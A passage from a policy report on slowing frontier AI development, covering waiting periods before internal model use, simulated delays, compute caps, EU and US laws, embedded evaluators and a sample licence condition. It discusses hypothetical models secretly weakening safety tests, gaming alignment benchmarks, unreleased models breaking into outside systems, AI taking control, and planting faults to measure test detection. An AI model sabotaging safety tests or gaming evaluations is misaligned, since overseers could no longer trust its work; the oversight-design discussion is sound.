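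The proposal would limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei describes this as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to write code for filtering data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it.

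The safety exception will cause arguments over mixed cases such as work against reward hacking. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that would avoid many of them. For each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the company would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. Employees could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days. This period would start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90, because problems that involve long tasks, memory or large groups of agents take longer to find.

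The hash establishes when the wait begins and which model it covers, which would otherwise be easy to dispute. Training has several stages, so a company could start the wait with an early version of a model and then use a later one that behaves differently. In annawang's version of the waiting period, the company may keep training during the wait. Forbidding this would give the company a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. New methods would also accumulate during the pause and produce a larger jump once training resumed.

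"Significantly greater" also needs a baseline. Suppose a gain of 10 points on some capability scale triggers the wait, and a company produces four versions, each 3 points better than the one before. If the auditor compares each version with its predecessor, none has to wait, even though the fourth is 12 points better than the model the company started with. annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed a wait, so the fourth would trigger a new one.

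In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. The body that sets the standards would then confirm or revoke the decision. Only someone outside the company could grant this waiver, whereas Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment at any time.

### How much a wait slows research

Each wait delays research by less than its own length, because researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose each new model takes 120 days of research at the speed a company manages with model A, and models B, C and D each double the speed of research. Without waits, the company builds B in 120 days, C in 60, D in 30 and E in 15.

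With a 14-day wait, researchers keep using A for 14 days after B is ready and complete 14 of the 120 days' work that C needs. They do the remaining 106 days' work with B at double speed, which takes 53 days. C therefore arrives after 67 days instead of 60, a delay of seven days. The same happens with D and E. The table also shows longer waits.

| Days to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 270-day wait |
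|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| C | 60 | 67 | 90 | 120 |
| D | 30 | 37 | 60 | 120 |
| E | 15 | 22 | 30 | 75 |
| **Total** | **225** | **246** | **300** | **435** |
| **Delay to E** | | **21** | **75** | **210** |

If the wait ends before the next model is finished, a wait of W days costs

W × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

The company loses half of each waiting period if each new model would double the speed of research, and about 9% if it would make research only 10% faster. These losses add up across models, so the total delay can exceed a single waiting period.

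Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's latest simulation of how AI might speed up its own development, which is much more detailed. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They explain that, as in the example, research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Adding up the waits would therefore overstate the delay. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be needed, and six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 37 in the simulation.

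*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September for slowing down so that work on the risks could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but they conclude that his proposals in their current form would not provide that much time.

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates, which use earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates agree fairly well with Gould and Bostock's figures. The delay is longer for later milestones, as expected if more models have gone through a wait by then.

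Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is longer than the simulated 14-day wait, but it affects one run, while the simulated waits recur with each new model. Anthropic's researchers also keep working in the meantime, so they can start the run in January with better methods than they had in November. Losing two and a half days over six weeks is roughly equivalent to research running 6% slower for that period. The estimate doesn't include any benefit from the better security and alignment that were Anthropic's reasons for the delay.

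For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting companies to using at most 15% of their compute to improve capabilities.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
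| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

### What the estimates depend on

Lifland's figures for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. He calls this generous. A law that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities would exempt some improvements, so it would delay research less.

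The estimates also depend on how much a new model speeds up research. METR, the independent evaluator, attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute, and the compute deserves part of the credit. He uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which

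progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If a new model doubles labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. In the invented example, a 14-day wait would then set progress back by 14 × (1 − 1/1.46), or about 4.4 days, instead of seven. Tadepalli takes his result as a reason to restrict compute for research.

A much larger uncertainty is when AI will reach these milestones. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures simulation that separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which researchers can check fairly directly. The second is judging whether what they measured reflects what they wanted, which is much harder to check. In the simulation, AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything in June 2027 if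 it improves quickly at both, and in February 2029 if it improves slowly at the second.

A wait that began in January 2027 would have about five months to work in the fast case and more than two years in the slow one. Changing one assumption moves the date by 20 months, nearly five times the effect of a 60-day wait. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians of wide distributions. The ranking of the measures deserves more trust than the estimated number of days, because most of these errors would affect all the measures in the same simulation.

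### Using only older models for research

In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a much longer wait. Companies could use an AI model to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. In the invented example, a 270-day wait delays model E by 210 days, because A is the best model the company can use while building B, C and D.

Under this rule, companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give outsiders time to find faults and adapt. The rule would delay development most if AI greatly speeds up research, which is when a slowdown would be most valuable. If each model in the example made research 10% faster instead of twice as fast, the delay to E would fall from 210 days to about 53. Someone who doubts that AI will accelerate its own development therefore has little reason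 to oppose the rule.

If a rule restricted only a company's internal use of its newest model, an outside company could still rent that model and do AI research with it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes restrictions on internal use from uniform ones that apply inside and outside the company. It also describes a capability-based version, in which researchers may use any model that is no more capable than what the company had some months ago. That would let a company switch its researchers to a newer model that was cheaper or safer but no more capable.

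Larsen and Dean rate caps on research compute as about as good as these lags, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when new models speed up research more. They think even the year gained from their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and they would use that year to put a more durable policy in place.

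### Whether short waits are worth having

Häggström wants the race to superintelligence to stop. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei's offer amounts to slowing down to 85. Lifland also wants a pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, but considers the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and would support a longer one. The 14-day wait is clearly a weak way to slow AI down, since even on Gould and Bostock's estimate it gains only about five weeks.

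Those weeks could still be valuable if evaluators use them to look for faults. Suppose they discover on the ninth day that a model secretly weakens the safety tests it helps to write. Without a wait, it might already have spent nine days working on its successor's training code, and engineers would have to find and check everything it had changed. The forecasts don't include this benefit because they count only days of delay. The simulations also suggest that waiting slows research only a little, because researchers who keep working with a slightly older model lose only part of the waiting time.

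A waiting period without required tests wastes this opportunity. A better rule would end the wait only after the minimum number of days has passed and named evaluators have reported on a list of tests fixed in advance. The evaluators would also need the power to extend the wait if they find a problem. Fourteen days contain ten business days, half the number in the EU Code's example, so a company that took the Code seriously would often need an extension.

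A company that waits alone risks falling behind its rivals. If American developers are a few months apart, a total delay of 37 days could erase much of any lead Anthropic had. A law that applied to all American developers would leave their order roughly unchanged, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at about four to eight months. The 126-day total delay from a 60-day wait is just over four months, so it could erase the whole lead at the low end of that range if Chinese companies kept working at full speed.

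Lifland and colleagues doubt that China could catch up quickly, because much of its progress comes from learning from American models and methods. They estimate that it would need about a year even if the United States stopped completely. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute, an advantage that grows as AI does more of the research. He says this advantage might not hold if, for instance, export controls on chips break down or China pools its compute and the United States cannot. Competition with China is therefore a poor reason to reject a 14-day period, but a more serious reason to be careful with a nine-month one.

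A short wait can also set a precedent. Lifland and colleagues argue that early slowdowns make later ones easier and teach companies and officials how to run them, and Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice. It would be better practice if Anthropic published which tests it ran during each wait, what they found and whether anyone asked to end the wait early. Otherwise, other companies may copy the 14-day wait without knowing whether it was long enough.

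Supporters of waiting periods also say they are easy to check, and the date itself is. But Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a delay on internal use requires verified records of compute, because a company could break the rule on chips that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the full website version of their proposal, describes suitable records. Each entry for internal use would show who ran which model, when, and any AI research jobs the model launched.

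If a company filed a model's hash on 1 March and had to wait 14 days, an auditor could search these records for research jobs that the model launched before 15 March. The auditor would also have to check that the records were complete. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. For a company with a million chip-hours in those two weeks, 6% is 60,000, which might be enough for a small team to use the new model to work on its successor without appearing in the records.

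## Making the protections binding on AI developers

A protection binds an AI developer only if someone outside the company can enforce it. OpenAI decided for itself what its 20% compute pledge meant, and Anthropic can end its 14-day waiting period whenever it likes. European and American laws now give outsiders some enforcement power, and members of Congress have proposed more. But the laws in force mostly require a company to write its own safety rules and follow them, and none sets a minimum for the compute, money, staff or test days devoted to safety.

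### The EU's "appropriate" resources

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the Code is voluntary but the Act is not. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta said it would, must satisfy the same articles by other means. Those duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

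The Code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divides responsibility for systemic risk among four groups:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they manage those risks and carries out risk assessments. This person may not also run research or product development.
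- An internal auditor tells the board whether the whole system works.

This division is sensible because the head of research remains responsible for risk, so nobody can treat safety as another office's job, and the executive who monitors it has no product to launch. But that executive's duties do not include stopping a release, and the chapter does not bar the chief executive from setting their pay. A large company may also choose a different structure, because the Code treats this one as sufficient but not compulsory.

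The Code also requires a company's leadership to oversee the allocation of "appropriate" resources to the people who manage risk. These must include staff, money, information and compute, and listing compute separately from money is useful. But "appropriate" is a weak requirement, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. If a company cut its safety researchers from 60 units of compute to 40 and called 40 appropriate, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, would have to show that 40 was too little. The company knows far more than the Office about what the researchers needed the other 20 for.

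A signatory could remove much of this vagueness itself. The Code requires each company to keep a written safety framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and explain every update in a changelog. At least once a year, the company must also list any times it departed from the framework. If the framework promised safety researchers 5% of all compute, the company would have to list any shortfall.

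### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and works in much the same way. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), major AI companies must publish and follow frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. A company may change its framework, but must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days.

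New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

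None of the three statutes sets a minimum for safety resources, so they can penalize a company for promising more than its competitors. Suppose company A promises 20 days of testing in its framework, company B promises "suitable" testing, and each gives a new model eight days. Company A has broken its framework, but company B may well have complied with its own. A lawyer who reads the statutes carefully would therefore advise a client to write a vague framework like company B's.

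An early dispute in California was over this kind of wording. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

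OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. The company admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report that accompanied the model.

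That answer depends on tests that OpenAI considered incomplete. OpenAI told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, backed by its internal experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

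Whoever was right, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met its conditions. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a state could address part of this problem by applying the same principle to safety frameworks. OpenAI would then have had a good reason to clarify the sentence before the model was ready, when it had less to lose from the stricter reading.

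The size of the penalty also matters. Nolan reports that fines under SB 53 could run into millions of dollars. If a model earns $5 million a day, a company that skips 12 days of promised testing gains $60 million in early sales. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would deter the company far better, since it would be $1.2 billion on a turnover of $40 billion.

### The White House accord and the proposals in Congress

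On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary, while its supporters called it "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

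The accord now has deadlines. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before there is a common standard to audit against. A company could reasonably start by having its auditor check its existing promises. But without a minimum size or budget for the safety team, a company could meet that part of the December deadline by giving a few existing employees a new title.

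*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three stronger proposals by members of Congress. None had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block a particular dangerous model, but it sets no binding safety standards for all frontier models to meet.
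- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be the easiest place to set a floor on safety margins, because a developer could not sell a model until the regulator approved it, as with the FDA and COVID-19 vaccines. But this would not cover a company's internal use of a model. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could monitor internal use, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If it passed in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, more than a year after AI surpasses top human experts in the faster of ronbodkin's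 two simulations.

The table puts the five questions from the start of the report to these instruments.

| | EU AI Act and Code | State laws | White House accord | Proposals in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Status* | The Act is law, the Code voluntary | Law in California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Voluntary | Bills and a discussion draft |
| *How much, against what base?* | "Appropriate" staff, money and compute | Whatever the company's framework promises | A safety team and an outside auditor | Possible limits on the growth of capabilities |
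| *Who is the holder?* | The company's leadership | The company | The company | The company, under a new regulator |
| *When may the holder release it?* | When it considers the remainder appropriate | When its framework allows, or after it changes the framework | When it chooses | As the regulator's rules allow |
| *How do outsiders check?* | Reports to the AI Office | Incident reports; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Outside auditors | Government evaluations, and embedded evaluators in one draft |
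| *What happens on a breach?* | Fines of up to 3% of turnover | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York | Damage to reputation | The government could block a dangerous model |

The measures in the first three columns are much stronger on checks than on required amounts. An auditor can establish that a company gave its safety researchers 2% of its compute, but can report a breach only if the company had promised more.

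### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. He now wants a law to require them, as one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider powers to slow frontier AI development. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators could use this access to observe a model's training, follow decisions about how the company uses the model, question employees and verify that the company keeps its commitments. They would quickly see if the company moved the safety team's chips to a product launch.

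METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outside review can achieve without a law. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to unreleased models.

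The most useful finding for anyone designing an audit is a discrepancy between a developer's public statement and its private report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document, which METR could read, expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below 2 and a higher figure described as plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but readers would have taken it to mean a lower figure.

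In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended share-offering document that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this statement on the models it expected rather than those it had, so it is unclear whether METR's review influenced it.

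METR could publish these conclusions but little of the evidence for them. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

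This was an improvement on earlier terms. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a review in October, under an agreement that predated the new access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company made no redactions that time. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto over the conclusions of the six METR staff now working in its offices. An evaluator free of such a veto can at least tell the public that something is wrong.

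It is fair to redact a report on dangerous acceleration so that it doesn't show other companies how to accelerate, but this is a weaker reason for withholding the evidence from everyone else. When a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the missing material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote for the company that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. A law could do better by giving a small group of government specialists the full text and requiring them to state publicly whether it supports the conclusions. They could also rule on disputed redactions, so that the company under review no longer makes the final decision.

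The other difficulty is evaluators' financial dependence on the developer. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard, but Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, does not. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Boeing's managers had a similar hold over the employees who acted for the FAA. The EU Code defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and Accenture would probably not qualify.

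Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says pooled or government funding would be better but neither exists yet. Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, or about $200 million a year. If five developers each paid that much to a public agency, the agency would have $1 billion a year to assign evaluators, and no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing one developer.

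A company can also withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient, so a legal duty to grant access should attach a consequence to refusal. The simplest is to treat a refused request as a failed check. If evaluators cannot see the compute records for a quarter, the regulator would assume that the company missed its floor in that quarter, so the company would gain nothing by hiding a shortfall.

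### OpenAI's safety committee

Unlike METR, OpenAI's internal Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured this power in October 2025, when they agreed to let OpenAI restructure. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit company's board, though he may attend the latter's meetings as an observer.

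This arrangement is stronger than the EU Code's monitoring executive, because the committee can stop a launch and the company cannot abolish the arrangement without breaking its word to two attorneys general. However, the agreed power covers releases, and the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still unreleased. Outsiders also cannot tell how the committee uses its power. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted or changed a release. A committee could publish how many releases it refuses each year, and how much staff and compute it has for its own tests, while keeping its technical reasons secret. Without its own staff and compute, it has to rely on the analysis of the people who want to launch.

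### What shareholders will accept

A protection that investors oppose may not last, even if the board has promised to keep it. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and on 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its next training run. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose by $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45.

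One day's share price shows very little about whether investors reward caution. The report gives no cause for the rise and does not state whether the announcement came before or after trading closed. The shares had also traded for less than two weeks, and prices often swing widely after a large public offering. To isolate the announcement's effect, an analyst would subtract the day's movement in similar companies' shares from the stock's own, then compare the remainder with the stock's usual daily swings, but six earlier trading days are too few to establish what is usual.

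Even if the rise were genuine, a designer could learn little from it about floors. Lifland estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, so investors may have seen it as good publicity at little cost. They could react differently to a permanent loss of 10% of the company's compute. A better test would be how the shares move over many such announcements, including a few that clearly cost money.

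### A sample licence condition

No American agency licenses frontier developers today, but a law like the MONITOR Act could create a licence in effect. A condition for a hypothetical developer might read:

> (1) In every quarter, the company will use at least 10% of its compute, meaning the work its chips can do, for safety research, and never less than in the same quarter a year earlier. Monitoring and product testing do not count as safety research. (2) A model must complete a test period if it scores at least 5 points higher on the regulator's capability index than the last model to complete one. The company will file a fingerprint of the model's weights. Employees may then use the model only for testing until 20 business days have passed and the evaluators have reported on every test on their list. (3) A safety director controls the reserved compute and the test period. The board's independent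 members appoint the director for six years, at a salary that does not depend on sales or the share price, and may dismiss the director early only with the regulator's consent. (4) Only the regulator may grant a waiver, for one named model or one quarter, and it will publish the waiver and its reasons within a week. If it does not answer a request, the requirement still applies. (5) Evaluators paid from an industry levy may read all compute records and question any employee. If the company refuses a request, the regulator will assume a breach. (6) If the company uses too little compute for safety research, it will add twice the shortfall in the next quarter. If it uses a model early, it will withdraw the model, restart the test period and pay 1% of its annual worldwide revenue.

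The numbers are invented, and a regulator would have to argue about each one. The 20 days come from the EU Code's example, and 10% is within the 5% to 20% that Lifland and colleagues suggested for a pilot.

Suppose the developer used 1,000 units of compute in the first quarter of last year, including 100 for safety research, and has only 800 in the same quarter this year. Ten percent would now be 80 units, but the floor stays at 100 because of the comparison with last year. Managers could still give safety research only 70, but they would then have to make up twice the 30-unit shortfall, or 60 units, in the second quarter. If the floor for that quarter is also 100, safety research would get 160 units, a fifth of the total.

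To deter cheating, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the profit from cheating. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, so a model that earns $10 million a day would bring in $280 million if the company skipped the whole test period. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the fine is $400 million, which is enough by itself only if the chance of detection is above 280/400, or 70%. The duty to withdraw the model and evaluators' ability to watch from inside both strengthen the deterrent considerably.

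The condition gives the regulator the power to grant waivers because any company officer would face the pressures that the floor is meant to resist. Karpf (2026) argues more broadly against self-regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Amodei runs the company that is currently winning the race.

The text would still let the developer cut its monitoring or replace experienced safety researchers with beginners, so a full licence would also need a monitoring standard and a list of qualified staff. Putting everything in one clause would make it very long, and the evaluators could report on monitoring and staffing from the start.

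A developer that wanted to bind itself sooner could put most of this condition into the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. California could then penalise it for missing its own floor. The developer could still rewrite the framework, but it could add a sentence delaying any weakening until 180 days after publication. Dropping the floor during a rush to launch would then probably break the law. Few developers will volunteer for this while their rivals' commitments stay vague, which is the main argument for imposing the same floor on all of them.

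### Foreign rivals

A developer bound by this condition would lose ground to one in a country without it. A 28-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 64 days (two months), based on linear interpolation between Gould and Bostock's results for 14-day and 60-day waits and not counting the effect of the reserved compute. ABC News quotes Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, while Lifland and colleagues put the lead at four to eight months. A two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if Chinese developers did not slow down at all.

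That is a substantial sacrifice, but it leaves a lead. A government can also apply the condition to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. CSET thinks the high cost of training makes developers unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions, so a rule in one large market could affect models sold elsewhere. The rule would not reach a foreign company that sells nothing in that market or publishes its weights for anyone to download. For those cases, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

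The condition should not include a general exception for foreign competition, because some rival will always be about to release a model. If a foreign model is causing real damage, the developer can request a waiver for the one model that would help counter it.

### Weak regulators

The NRC had the legal power to close Davis-Besse but accepted a compromise. A new AI regulator would probably have less expertise than the NRC and face far richer companies. It might also answer to politicians who want faster AI development or want to favour one company over another.

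The condition therefore leaves the regulator as little as possible to do. The floor stays in force if nobody acts, the missing compute doubles automatically, and each waiver becomes public within a week. If a company on good terms with the regulator gets four waivers while its rivals get none, that will attract attention. Congress could also put the numbers in the statute, as it did with the eight-hour nursing rule, which outlasted CMS's staffing floor.

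Others can act when a regulator will not. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also thinks that a company that obeys AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes by not taking reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and both doubt that liability alone is enough. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and a court cannot restore the testing time a company skipped. But the prospect of a lawsuit gives insurers and directors their own reason to ask whether the company met its floor. None of this would stop a determined government from repealing the condition.

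### Outdated tests

A licence that names particular tests will soon be out of date, and a model may do well on them without being safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. She worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support either. If she is right, 20 days of testing could produce a long report that reveals little about whether a model is safe.

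For this reason, the sample condition fixes the length of the test period and leaves the list of tests to the evaluators. They could revise the list every quarter and add tests after a model arrives, but could not remove any until that model has completed the period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeating a few old tests alongside the new ones would at least show whether models are changing.

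Evaluators also need to measure the tests themselves. One way is to train copies of a model with deliberately planted faults, such as a habit of weakening safety code, and see how many a separate team can find. Suppose one new model in five has a serious fault, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If they catch six planted faults in ten, a model that passes still has a 9% chance of hiding one:

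0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.09

If the evaluators catch nine in ten planted faults, the figure is about 2%. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so both figures are probably too optimistic. But a falling catch rate would be a clear warning that the tests had become outdated, and the licence could automatically lengthen the test period until the evaluators had better tests.
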